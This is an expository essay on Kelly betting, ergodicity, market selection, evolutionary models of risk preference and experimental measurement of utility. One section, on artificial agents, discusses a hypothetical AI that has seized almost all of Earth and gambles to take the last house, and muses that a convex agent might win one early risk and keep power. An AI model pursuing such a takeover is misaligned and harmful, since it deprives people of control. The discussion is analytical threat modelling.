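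Maximising the median has the same weakness, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. The Kelly rule comes close to maximising every percentile of wealth at once over a long series of bets. If it maximised them all exactly, every expected-utility agent that prefers more money would adopt it. In any finite series, however, staking everything does better in the luckiest cases.

One reader replied to Demski that an agent with linear utility can arrive at the Kelly rule. The agent compares two strategies on a sample of runs, lets the length of the runs go to infinity, and only then lets the number of runs go to infinity. The order again matters, because an agent that takes these limits in reverse stakes everything.

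Demski had also hoped that a long future of betting would push most agents towards logarithmic utility in the short run. Future bets can change what money is worth now. For example, $2.50 is useless to someone who needs exactly $5 for a bus fare, unless they can make a fair double-or-nothing bet, which gives them a 50% chance of catching the bus. But Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that agents with power utility stake the same share of their wealth however many independent bets remain. On the 60% bet, an agent with square-root utility always stakes 38%, and one whose utility is −1/x always stakes 10%.

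Samuelson pressed this objection for decades, partly in letters to William Ziemba, a specialist in investment and betting. Ziemba (2016) reports in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that Samuelson imagined three investors choosing between cash and a stock equally likely to quadruple or to lose three quarters of its value.

| Investor | Utility of wealth w | Share held in the stock | Typical growth per period |
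|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | √w | 100% | 0% |
| Dick | ln w | 50% | 25% |
| Harriet | −1/w | 22% | 18% |

Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to copy him. By her own utility function, one period of his portfolio is worth the same as leaving all her money in cash, while one period of hers is worth a guaranteed gain of 11%. The loss compounds, so over 20 periods her own policy is worth a guaranteed 8.2 times her starting wealth, while Dick's is still worth only what she started with. Samuelson agreed that Dick would almost certainly end up richer than Harriet or Tom if they all kept investing, but he denied that this gave them a reason to copy Dick.

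Ziemba accepts the mathematics but defends betting by the Kelly rule. He simulated a thousand gamblers who each started with 1,000 units and made 700 bets with an average return of 1.14 units per unit staked. When they followed the Kelly rule, 87% ended ahead and 17% had more than 100 times their starting wealth, but one finished with 18 units. When they staked half as much, 95% ended ahead and the worst result was 145 units, but only one gambler had more than 100 times their starting wealth.

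Ziemba also draws on Harry Markowitz, who thought an investor could fairly be said to do better in the long run if she eventually gets ahead and stays ahead for ever. With probability one, the Kelly investor does this against anyone who keeps to a fixed portfolio with a lower expected logarithm of returns. But Markowitz granted that if an investor has a fixed utility function for final wealth, such as Harriet's, the expected utility of following the Kelly rule need not get closer to the best available as the game gets longer. It does get closer if her utility depends instead on the rate of growth she achieved.

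John Wentworth reads the Kelly rule as a selection theorem, meaning a result about which kinds of agent a selection process favors. On this reading, the rule predicts that, where its conditions hold, the agents with most of the money will bet as if they wanted a high expected logarithm of wealth, but it gives nobody a reason to want that. Samuelson's objection doesn't apply to this version, since he agreed that Dick would end up ahead. But the conditions are restrictive, because returns must multiply and the bets must be independent. Many high-frequency traders, for example, exploit opportunities so small that they couldn't invest twice as much even if they had it, so their gains add up instead of compounding.

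Demski ended up less impressed by the arguments for Kelly betting than when he began. He still considers it a decent rule of thumb for people, because he thinks there is separate evidence that their utility for money is roughly logarithmic.

### Growth rates in place of utility functions

Peters wants to do without the utility function. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time, for one agent, equals its expected value across all possible outcomes. Wealth in his coin game isn't ergodic, since the expected value rises while nearly every player's wealth falls. Peters argues that an agent should maximise the growth rate of wealth, which is ergodic.

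The right measure of growth depends on how wealth changes. If an agent repeatedly wins or loses fixed sums, its growth rate is the dollars gained per round, and maximising that looks like linear utility. If it wins or loses fixed proportions of its wealth, its growth rate is the change in the logarithm of wealth per round, and maximising that looks like logarithmic utility. Peters infers that people who seem to differ in courage may instead differ in their circumstances. He also objects that expected utility averages over outcomes the agent will never live through, as if it could share its winnings with copies of itself in parallel universes.

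Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time or parallel universes. The theory ranks probability distributions, and an agent can use an average to rank the options in a single choice without receiving that average. The standard justifications, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, don't involve repeated choices.

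They also give a case in which maximising growth goes wrong. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes:

- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in each round, for certain.
- Process B multiplies her wealth by ten in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000.

Under A she ends with a thousandth of a cent. Under B she has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million. But the rare disaster is so extreme that B has a far lower expected growth rate, with wealth falling by an average of 19 powers of ten per round, compared with three under A. The growth-maximiser therefore chooses A. An agent with logarithmic utility for wealth would do the same, so the example is an equally strong objection to using the logarithm for wealth near zero. Peters could reply that his rule concerns the long run and that three rounds are too few. But the rule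 would then give no guidance on most large decisions, which people face only a few times.

Doctor and colleagues add that people care about what they consume along the way, for example while raising children, and that growth rates aren't defined for outcomes without quantities. Demski objects to the choice of growth measure. Peters can say that the logarithm comes from the way wealth multiplies, but that gives an agent that wants dollars no reason to prefer a high percentage return to a high expected number of dollars. Demski does credit Peters with a real alternative to standard decision theory, one in which a probability has to describe a long series of trials. But one decision can belong to many different imaginary series, and Demski knows of no proof that only one quantity is the right one to average.

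### Markets in which traders set the odds

Traders in a market bet against each other, unlike a gambler at fixed odds, who doesn't affect the terms of her bets. Blume and Easley illustrate the outcome using Arrow securities, each of which pays 1 unit if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise.

Suppose rain is 60% likely each day. Two traders start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility and save at the same rate. One correctly believes that the chance of rain is 60%, and the other believes it is 50%. A trader with logarithmic utility divides her savings between the securities in proportion to her probabilities, so the first puts 60% on rain and 40% on dry weather. The price of each security is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, so the rain security initially costs 0.55.

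Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These are the Kelly bettor's gains and losses from a 20% stake, so the ratio typically grows by 2% a day. After 100 days with 60 days of rain, the first trader has 88% of the wealth, and the price of the rain security has moved most of the way to 0.60. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth eventually holds nearly all the wealth, and the price stays wrong.

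In 1992, Blume and Easley studied traders who each follow some rule for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets, whether or not any preferences justify the rule. If one trader's rule gives her a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than anyone else's, she eventually owns everything. A trader has the highest possible growth rate if she saves at least as large a share of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings according to the true probabilities. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would do this. A rational trader with another utility function can lose everything to her, or even to a trader whose rule no rational preferences could produce.

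Later theorems reached a different conclusion. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, analysed expected-utility traders who live for ever and choose how much to consume at each date. They assumed complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley also assumed that the total amount to consume stays within fixed limits and that everyone's utility is strictly concave, with a slope that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Each trader then has a survival index:

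ln(discount factor) − distance of beliefs from the truth

The discount factor measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.99 values utility tomorrow at 99% of the same utility today. The distance is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happens to the trader's probability for it. For the trader who puts the chance of rain at 50%, the distance is 0.020, which equals the Kelly growth rate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that her consumption goes to zero.

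The index doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function. In these markets, how the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities changes over time depends only on their patience and how well each predicted events. If one trader keeps doing worse, her marginal utility grows without limit relative to the other's. Since nobody can consume more than the fixed total, this can happen only if her consumption goes to zero. Curvature affects how quickly it falls. If the ratio grows by 2% a period, a vanishing trader with square-root utility loses about 4% of her consumption each period, and one whose utility is −1/x loses about 1%.

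The 1992 result is compatible with this because it took saving rates as given. A trader who chooses how much to save can make up for a slow-growing portfolio by consuming less of it. Patience can also make up for inaccurate beliefs. A trader who knows the true chance of rain but has a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of −0.041, while the one who believes it is 50% has an index of −0.030 if her discount factor is 0.99. The second trader eventually holds almost all the wealth, and the price of rain settles at 0.50.

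So curvature is irrelevant here only among traders whose utility functions are concave. The theorem doesn't cover linear or convex utility, or exponential utility, whose slope at zero is finite. It therefore doesn't guarantee that agents who stake everything will survive.

Curvature matters again if the economy grows, as Yan (2008) and several other economists showed. In Blume and Easley's simple version, traders have power utility, and each trader's index falls by the growth rate times her relative risk aversion. Suppose total consumption grows by 2% a period. A trader with correct beliefs and a relative risk aversion of 2 then loses 0.04 from her index, while one who believes 50% and has a relative risk aversion of ½ loses 0.01. The second trader also loses 0.020 through her mistaken beliefs, but this is less than her 0.03 advantage from growth. If the two are equally patient, the second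 trader ends up with nearly everything. In a shrinking economy, the more risk-averse trader has the advantage.

Blume and Easley warn against treating this as a reward for taking risks, because it would happen even if the growth were certain. A trader with strongly concave utility wants similar consumption at every date, so when she expects to be richer later, she consumes more now and saves less.

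When markets are incomplete, a trader with correct beliefs may still lose wealth share to one with wrong beliefs. In one example, two traders with square-root utility buy the same asset. One knows that it doubles her money each period, and the other wrongly thinks that it triples it. The optimist saves more because of her mistake, and after ten periods the better-informed trader has about 2% of their combined wealth. The better-informed trader can't profit from the optimist's error because no security lets her bet against it. If one existed, the optimist's share of wealth would fall toward zero.

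Economists know less about agents that don't follow expected utility. Scott Condie studied traders who have a whole set of probabilities and judge each portfolio by the least favourable one. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, such traders can survive beside expected-utility traders with correct beliefs, but they don't affect prices. If the economy does face risk and the true probabilities lie inside their set, they vanish, either because they forgo the reward for bearing risk or because they invest as if their beliefs were wrong. This counts against one alternative to expected utility when markets are complete, but it doesn't cover agents that weight known probabilities, like those in Yaari's theory.

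### Whether artificial agents would be concave or convex

Readers of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* debated what selection implies for artificial agents. The essay describes an agent whose utility doubles with every extra bit of memory it controls. The agent has taken over all of Earth except one house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy everything. Its plan for seizing the house has a one in 80 billion chance of working. The agent tries because the extra memory would multiply its utility by far more than 80 billion, and it is destroyed.

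According to the essay, training might produce convex agents if developers increase the reward for late, small gains to keep a system learning as improvements become harder to find. Based on an example of this practice, the essay considers it unlikely to make utility rise faster than in proportion to resources. Systems would also learn to delay finding a solution if the reward for it kept growing.

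Several readers thought that convex agents would be no threat in the long run, because they would gamble until they had almost certainly lost everything. A more intelligent convex agent would find these gambles sooner. One reader claimed that the Kelly rule makes any rational agent concave if it plays repeatedly. Another replied that the rule applies only to agents that are already concave. The reply is closer to the truth, because repeated betting changes which agents still have money but doesn't change their preferences.

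The argument from ruin also needs a steady supply of all-or-nothing gambles. An agent can bet only against someone who has resources to lose. If it ever acquires everything, it has no one left to bet with, so a convex agent might maximise its chance of reaching that position. It may also believe that the resources it could ever obtain are limited. Or it may expect most of its utility to come from a breakthrough in physics, and so build a large research capacity before risking anything. According to the essay's writer, a system with many copies of itself may also find few occasions to stake its survival. A convex agent might therefore take one enormous risk early, win, and then keep what it has.

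Such an agent might also accept a bargain. One reader suggested that the owner of the house could offer it a lottery with slightly better odds than the attack. The agent would get the house if it won, and would shut down and give back the world if it lost. It would prefer this to attacking, but after the draw the loser would no longer have a reason to keep the agreement, so each side would need a way to enforce it.

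## Selection by reproduction

Betting redistributes wealth among agents whose preferences are already fixed. In biology, offspring can inherit their parents' way of choosing between risks, so choices that produce more offspring also spread the preferences behind them. The relevant quantity is then the number of offspring instead of money.

### Separate draws and shared draws

*A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) models a large population in which each individual inherits a type that determines how it chooses between lotteries over numbers of offspring. Individuals don't need to want offspring or know the odds. Over many generations, the type with the highest long-run growth comes to make up nearly the whole population.

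Suppose each member of a risky type has an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring, while members of a safe type average 2.2 in every generation. If the risky individuals' outcomes are independent, about half have 1 offspring and half have 4, so the type multiplies by 2.5 per generation. After ten generations, it has grown 3.6 times as much as the safe type.

If one draw decides for all of them, the risky type multiplies by either 1 or 4 each generation. Over two generations, one with each outcome, it multiplies by 4, while the safe type multiplies by 2.2² = 4.84. The safe type therefore eventually takes over, but this can take a long time. After 100 generations, the risky type still has about a 10% chance of having grown more.

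Risk is idiosyncratic when each individual's outcome is drawn separately and aggregate when all individuals share one draw. Okasha gives predators as a likely source of idiosyncratic risk and harsh winters as a standard source of aggregate risk. Most real risks fall between the two.

The winning type chooses as if its utility were linear in offspring when risk is purely idiosyncratic, and as if it were logarithmic when risk is purely aggregate and all members of the type must choose alike. The logarithmic result resembles the Kelly rule for repeated bets. The linear result has no counterpart for a lone gambler, because she stakes her wealth on one draw at a time, while a thousand animals of one type can make a thousand separate draws in a generation.

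Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proved that agents with logarithmic utility almost certainly come to make up nearly all of the population. His proof assumes that the number of offspring is proportional to resources and that everyone in a generation has the same luck. Okasha objects that this is a special case, so the proof doesn't show that evolution generally produces logarithmic utility.

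Sinn also points out that no amount of growth can make up for a repeated risk of extinction. If all members of a type share a 1% risk of leaving no offspring in each generation, the type has a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000. If each individual faced that risk independently, the type would lose only about 1% of its growth per generation.

### Why a utility function over one's own offspring fails

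The same individual odds can also arise from a mixture of shared and separate risk. In the second row of the table, good and bad years are equally common. Each individual has an 80% chance of 4 offspring in a good year and a 20% chance in a bad one.

| How the type draws 1 or 4 offspring | Average offspring in good and bad years | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |
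| Partly together | 3.4 and 1.6 | 2.33 |
| All together | 4 and 1 | 2 |

In every row, an individual that doesn't know what kind of year is coming has an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring. Any utility function over its own offspring therefore gives the three rows the same expected utility. But selection favours the first two over a steady 2.2 offspring, and a steady 2.2 over the third, so no such function can represent the choices it favours.

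The general rule takes an ordinary average of offspring within each state of the environment, then a geometric average across states:

long-run growth = r(s₁)^p(s₁) × r(s₂)^p(s₂) × …

Here r(s) is the type's average number of offspring in state s, and p(s) is the probability of that state. Garrabrant's score for the married couple has the same form, with the spouses' expected utilities in place of r(s).

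In Robson's model, selection can even favour a dominated choice. In an example that Okasha discusses, one option gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, depending on a single coin toss. The other gives each individual a separate even chance of 8.5 or 1. Anyone who cares only about their own offspring should choose the first. But a type that always chooses it grows by an average factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation, while a type that always chooses the second grows by a factor of 4.75.

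### Offspring relative to everyone else's

A type can do better if its members don't all make the same choice. Suppose all the risky individuals share one draw, and 11 of every 36 members of a mixed type take the 1-or-4 gamble while the rest take the steady 2.2. The mixed type multiplies by 1.83 in bad years and 2.75 in good ones. Its long-run growth factor is 2.245 a year, higher than either pure type's. Biologists call this bet-hedging. If every available option leaves no offspring in some kind of year, a type can last only if its members choose differently.

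In this population, a gambler has 1/1.83 = 0.55 times the average number of offspring in bad years and 4/2.75 = 1.45 times the average in good ones. A member that plays safe has 1.2 times the average in bad years and 0.8 times in good ones. Both choices therefore give an expected relative number of offspring of exactly 1. If everybody played safe, a lone gambler would expect 1.14 times the average. Individuals who cared about their relative number of offspring would therefore take up gambling until 11 in 36 gambled.

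If an individual's utility is its number of offspring divided by the population's average, maximising expected utility leads it to make the choices that selection favours. Okasha credits Philip Curry and Alan Grafen with this general point, which draws on work by the biologist John McNamara. Defining utility this way restores expected utility by describing outcomes more fully. Unlike "0 from a flip that might have paid 100", a relative number of offspring doesn't depend on what might have happened, and an individual could have it for certain.

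### Okasha's case for non-expected utility

Okasha nevertheless argues that evolution is linked most closely with theories that reject expected utility. One of his reasons is that selection can produce caution in two ways. Each extra unit of food may add fewer offspring than the last, or variation in the number of offspring may itself slow a type's growth. He compares the difference between these to the distinction between diminishing value and real aversion to risk. The economist Maurice Allais defended that distinction, and it separates Buchak's Alice from Bob.

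The biologist John Gillespie gave approximate formulas for the second effect. Under aggregate risk, fitness is the average number of offspring minus half the variance. Under idiosyncratic risk, it is the average minus the variance divided by the size of the population. Idiosyncratic risk therefore lowers fitness by almost nothing in a large population, but by more in a small one.

Okasha's other main reason is a formula by McNamara that represents selection as averaging offspring with distorted probabilities. It divides each state's probability by the population's average offspring in that state, then rescales these weights to add up to 1. In the bet-hedging population, the two kinds of year are equally likely, but the bad year gets a weight of 60% and the good year 40%. The gamble then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 offspring, the same as playing safe.

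This resembles probability weighting but differs from Yaari's and Quiggin's versions. Suppose an individual could have 4 offspring in bad years and 1 in good ones. McNamara's weights give this gamble a value of 2.8, because each offspring is a larger share of the next generation when others have few. A rank-dependent agent considers only its own prizes and their probabilities, so it would value this gamble the same as the original one. McNamara's weights are closer to the betting odds of the agent that will be poorer if it rains. Okasha accepts that it is an open question whether rank-dependent utility or prospect theory has an evolutionary basis.

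He also cites experiments in which rats violated the independence axiom in much the same way as people. A common evolutionary origin could explain this, but that origin need not be shared reproductive risk.

His own conclusion about whether evolution produces expected-utility maximisers is tentative. Evolution could do so by giving animals a utility that depends on how many offspring they have relative to others, but an animal would then have to keep track of how many offspring everyone else was having. If this is too difficult, selection may produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and sometimes violate expected utility as a result.

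### From food to offspring

Animals mostly choose between sources of food, so the shape of their utility also depends on how food becomes offspring. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) write f(x) for the expected offspring from x units of resources. Under idiosyncratic risk, selection favours the highest expected f(x), so f is the utility function for food. If f is concave, the animal should be risk-averse about food even though selection is neutral towards risks in offspring.

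In Okasha's example, an animal chooses between 5 units of food for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9 units. The table shows the certain amount of food that gives the animal's type the same long-run growth as the gamble.

| | Offspring proportional to food | Offspring proportional to the square root of food |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 5 | 4 |
| One shared draw | 3 | 3 |

The square root makes no difference in the second row, because log √x is half of log x. An observer who saw an animal take 3 units instead of the gamble couldn't tell from that choice whether extra food had diminishing returns.

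The relation between food and offspring can also favour risk-taking. If only the best-fed tenth of a population breeds, animals that gamble on 9 units will take all the breeding places from those that accept 5. This kind of cut-off is called truncation selection. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* reports simulations in which it gives qualitatively different results from reproduction in proportion to payoff.

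Robson and Robalino also explain why an animal might have a utility function for food instead of one for offspring. Suppose option A gives 2 offspring with probability ⅔ and otherwise 1, while option B gives 2 with probability ⅓ and otherwise 1. An animal that tries each option once and keeps whichever did better, choosing at random after a tie, ends up with B a third of the time. An inherited preference for A avoids this mistake because it reflects the experience of many ancestors. An animal with an inherited utility function for food can still use its own knowledge of where to find it.

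### Why attitudes to risk might vary

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models individuals who start with arbitrary ways of choosing between two actions and whose offspring behave exactly as they do. Suppose it rains in 60% of generations. Rain drowns the young of everyone who nests in the valley, and dry weather kills the young of everyone who nests on the hill. The type whose numbers grow fastest nests on the hill 60% of the time. If the weather were independent for each individual, the fastest-growing type would always nest on the hill.

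In experiments, people sometimes guess each result about as often as it occurs, although they would do better by always guessing the more common one. *To maximize or randomize?* suggests that they may be applying preferences formed under shared risk to bets where the risks are separate.

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, used a binary-choice model of this kind to study attitudes to risk. They found that risk aversion emerges when reproductive risk is correlated across individuals, and risk neutrality when it isn't. Mixtures of correlated and uncorrelated risk produce other risk preferences. The result agrees with Robson's, but it also shows that selection can produce apparent risk aversion in behaviour that involves no deliberation.

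These models explain why attitudes to risk might differ between populations with different histories, while *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) explains why they might differ within a population. In its model, everyone in a generation chooses between a guaranteed number of offspring and a risky alternative whose outcome is the same for all who take it. If some individuals are bolder than others, only some take the risk, so the population hedges without anyone needing to randomise.

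They prove that in the best possible population, the boldest individual values the gamble at its ordinary average and the most cautious values it at its harmonic average. For a gamble that yields 1 or 4 offspring, these averages are 2.5 and 1.6. When the safe alternative yields 2.2, the best share of gamblers is again 11 in 36, or about 31%. If everyone has power utility and relative risk aversion is spread evenly between 0 and 2, about 30% will gamble.

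Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices with randomly drawn odds and payoffs. The table shows how far each population's growth per generation fell short of the best possible.

| Population | Shortfall in growth |
|---|---|
| Everyone always gambles | 30.2% |
| Everyone always plays safe | 29.8% |
| Everyone has linear utility | 7.7% |
| Everyone has utility −1/x | 7.6% |
| Everyone has logarithmic utility | 2.1% |
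| Relative risk aversion spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

The best population requires some individuals to violate the independence axiom. Its median member prefers 3 offspring for certain to a gamble with a ¾ chance of 1.5 and a ¼ chance of 20, but reverses that preference when each option is mixed half and half with an even chance of 10 or 15. Heller and Nehama suggest that the burden of the brainpower needed for such complicated preferences would outweigh the extra 0.14% of growth. They don't model that burden, so this part of their case for expected utility is a conjecture.

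Varied attitudes to risk persist in this model because everyone has the same genes, which develop into different attitudes in different individuals. If children inherited their parents' attitudes, the logarithmic type would displace the others under shared risk. Heller and Nehama cite life-insurance data in which about 80% of people have relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. This fits their prediction, but the data concern money, and they note that the range would shift upwards if the number of offspring rose ever more slowly with consumption.

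### Luck that runs in families

Offspring may also inherit their parent's luck, for example by copying a successful way of finding food. *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving* (Heller and Robson, 2021) models this as a birth rate that passes from parent to child until a descendant draws a new rate. It proves that the population then grows faster than the average birth rate in the lottery, because families with a high rate multiply quickly until they draw a new one.

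In their example, each draw has a 10% chance of giving a birth rate of 5% a year and otherwise gives a rate of zero, so the average is 0.5%. Suppose there are no deaths and each individual draws a new rate once every 25 years on average. Heller and Robson's formula then gives growth of 2% a year. Although only 10% of draws give the high rate, 40% of the population has it at any time, because only those individuals have children.

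A small chance of a very high birth rate therefore adds to growth far out of proportion to its probability. If birth rates rise ever more slowly with consumption, selection favours people who are cautious about most gambles but like those with a small chance of a very large prize. Heller and Robson suggest that this may explain why people who are generally risk-averse buy lottery tickets. The explanation works only if success stayed in families for long enough and depended on a draw that most families lost.

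### A challenge and an experiment

Heller and Robson used a model in continuous time, where the usual penalty for shared risk can disappear. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which a whole population's birth rate switches between two values. If the rate spends half its time at each value, the population's long-run growth rate is the average of the two, the same as under separate draws. But the model assumes that individuals of every age have the same birth and death rates. Robson and Larry Samuelson showed that the difference between shared and separate risk generally returns when these rates depend on age, as they do in any species that can't breed at birth. Separate risk is then usually better, though not always.

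Robson and Robalino ask whether people actually dislike shared risk more. They report an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which participants chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The participant received a fixed sum per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25 boxes, but participants playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

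In another version, the participant also chose the stack height for 30 other people, and one laser decided the result for everyone. Participants took slightly less risk than when they played alone, although their own odds at any given height were the same. The exponent of the power utility function fitted to their choices fell by about 0.012, from 0.738. Robson and Robalino compare the size of this fall to the difference in risk aversion between men and women.

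People might be more careful when choosing for others, so in another version each participant chose only her own stack but still shared a laser with the other 30. She again took less risk. When the researchers hung her stack from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost, the extra caution disappeared.

The results count against any theory in which people care only about their own payoffs, including expected utility and rank-dependent utility applied to those payoffs. They fit the evolutionary prediction, but people could make the same choices if they cared for other reasons about how they do relative to others. The effect is also small, and 30 fellow participants are a poor model of an ancestral population.

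### Agents that don't reproduce

A committee or a government has no offspring, so these models can't show that its utility should be linear or logarithmic in any quantity. They might apply to a firm if others copied its investment rule in proportion to its success. One would then need to know how many copies each result produced and whether the firms using the rule shared the same risks. If nobody copies the rule, the firm's success or failure need not make the shape of its utility function more or less common.

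The models also don't show what agents that do reproduce ought to want, just as Dick's greater wealth in Samuelson's example gave Harriet no reason to copy him. Most people don't want as many children as possible. Sinn gives the desire for sex as an example of a preference that once led to offspring but, with contraception, no longer has to.

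## Laboratory measurements of utility curvature

Models of natural selection predict different utility curves for different mixtures of shared and separate risk. Researchers can also look for the curve directly by asking people to choose between gambles and sure sums. But as Yaari's theory showed, a single certainty equivalent can't separate how a person values prizes from how she weights probabilities.

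### Why one prize isn't enough

For *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. On each trial, a computer showed a gamble and seven sure sums, and the student chose between the gamble and each sum. A second set of more closely spaced sums then narrowed down the certainty equivalent. The students received a flat fee regardless of their choices.

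The median student valued an even chance of $0 or $100 at $36. A utility function of about x^0.68 would explain this answer, and so would linear utility if the student weighted a 50% chance as 36%.

Varying only the probability of winning can't distinguish utility curvature from probability weighting. For chances of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of winning $100, the median certainty equivalents were $14, $25, $36, $52 and $78. An expected-utility theorist can read these as points on a utility curve, with a utility of 0.05 at $14, 0.25 at $25 and so on. A defender of Yaari's theory can read the same numbers as probability weights, with a 5% chance counting as 14%. Both interpretations fit all five medians exactly.

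They make different predictions for a $50 prize. In the table, straight lines join the five points.

| Gamble | Median answer | Predicted by the utility curve | Predicted by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $50 | $9 | $15 | $8 |
| 50% chance of $50 | $21 | $30 | $18 |
| 90% chance of $50 | $37 | $45 | $36 |

The weights come much closer but slightly underestimate all three answers. This suggests that utility is also a little concave, since people gave up proportionally less for the smaller prize. The comparison is rough because it uses medians, but it shows why an experiment has to vary prizes and probabilities separately.

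### The Allais choices

Some patterns of choice rule out every utility curve. The Allais choices, on which Gustafsson based a money pump, are an example. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery that could instead pay $5 million or nothing. If u is their utility function, with prizes in millions, then

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

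0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise:

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the previous inequality. The derivation does not depend on the shape of u, so a concave, convex or wavy curve would fail equally.

Probability weights can reconcile the two choices. Under the rank-dependent formula, the choices require 1 − w(0.99) to be larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10), so raising a probability from 99% to certainty must count for more than raising it from 10% to 11%. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used the term "certainty effect" for people's tendency to give too little weight to merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones.

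Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal without stating any probabilities. They asked 156 money managers to choose between two bets on how much the Dow Jones index would change by the next day. The first paid $25,000 whatever happened. The second paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68%. In another pair, the bets were the same except that both paid nothing below 30 points, and 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. Since both bets lost the same payoff, independence requires the same choice in both pairs, but 53% of the managers switched from the safer bet to the riskier one. In a similar test using bets on a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students made the same switch. Tversky and Kahneman paid a randomly chosen tenth of the students according to one of their choices.

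### Fitting both functions at once

To summarise the 25 students' answers, Tversky and Kahneman fitted two formulas to each person. One gives the value of a gain or loss x, measured from what the person has now:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ × (−x)^α for losses

The other gives the weight of a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median estimates were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, a 5% chance of a gain counts as 13%, a 50% chance as 42%, and a 90% chance as 71%.

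The curve for gains is only slightly concave. On its own, it would lower the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $0 or $100 from $50 to about $45. The probability weights alone would lower it to $42, and the two together lower it to $37.

The estimates also imply a pattern that no uniformly concave curve can produce. People mostly avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and take risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. All four parts of this "fourfold pattern" appeared in 22 of the 25 students. But individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55.

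Measured utility bent most sharply at zero. Students who could lose $20 or win $50 at even odds would accept a possible loss of $50 instead only if the possible win rose to $112. They wanted to win $62 more to make up for losing $30 more. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the three fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose, the students wanted only $29 more in the higher payoff to make up for $30 less in the lower one. A smooth utility function for total wealth can't plausibly bend so much within $70.

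The fitted curve doesn't predict the usual choices at the stakes in the Allais paradox. With an exponent of 0.88 and the median weights, a person would choose the gamble over the sure $1 million. With the same weights, the exponent would have to be between about 0.03 and 0.24 to produce both of the usual choices. Tversky and Kahneman's largest prize was $400, and a power curve that fits choices over such prizes well can predict choices over millions badly.

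### The trade-off method

When researchers fit formulas for utility and probability weighting together, an error in one can distort the other. Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* introduced a way to measure utility without knowing the weights.

The researcher picks an event, two reference sums, r and the larger R, and a starting amount x₀ that is larger than both. The participant then names the amount x₁ that would make these two gambles equally good:

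- x₁ if the event happens, and r if it doesn't
- x₀ if the event happens, and R if it doesn't

Let π be the weight the participant gives to the event. Then

π × u(x₁) + (1 − π) × u(r) = π × u(x₀) + (1 − π) × u(R)

which rearranges to

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = (1 − π)/π × [u(R) − u(r)]

The researcher then replaces x₀ with x₁ and asks for the amount x₂ that restores indifference. The right-hand side is unchanged, so going from x₁ to x₂ must add as much utility as going from x₀ to x₁. Repeating the question produces a series of amounts that are equally spaced in utility, whatever π is.

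For example, suppose r is 10, R is 80 and x₀ is 100, and the event is a fair coin landing heads. An agent with linear utility and undistorted probabilities answers 170, 240 and 310. A second agent, also with linear utility, treats a 50% chance as 25% and answers 310, 520 and 730. The steps are equal in both series, so the method correctly finds linear utility for both agents.

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on money, using these values of r, R and x₀ in thousands of German marks or Dutch guilders. The event was one candidate's victory in a foreign election, and participants were given no probabilities. The usable answers, from 13 finance researchers, averaged 215, 345, 503 and 709. The steps grow from 115 to 206, so each further mark adds less utility than the last.

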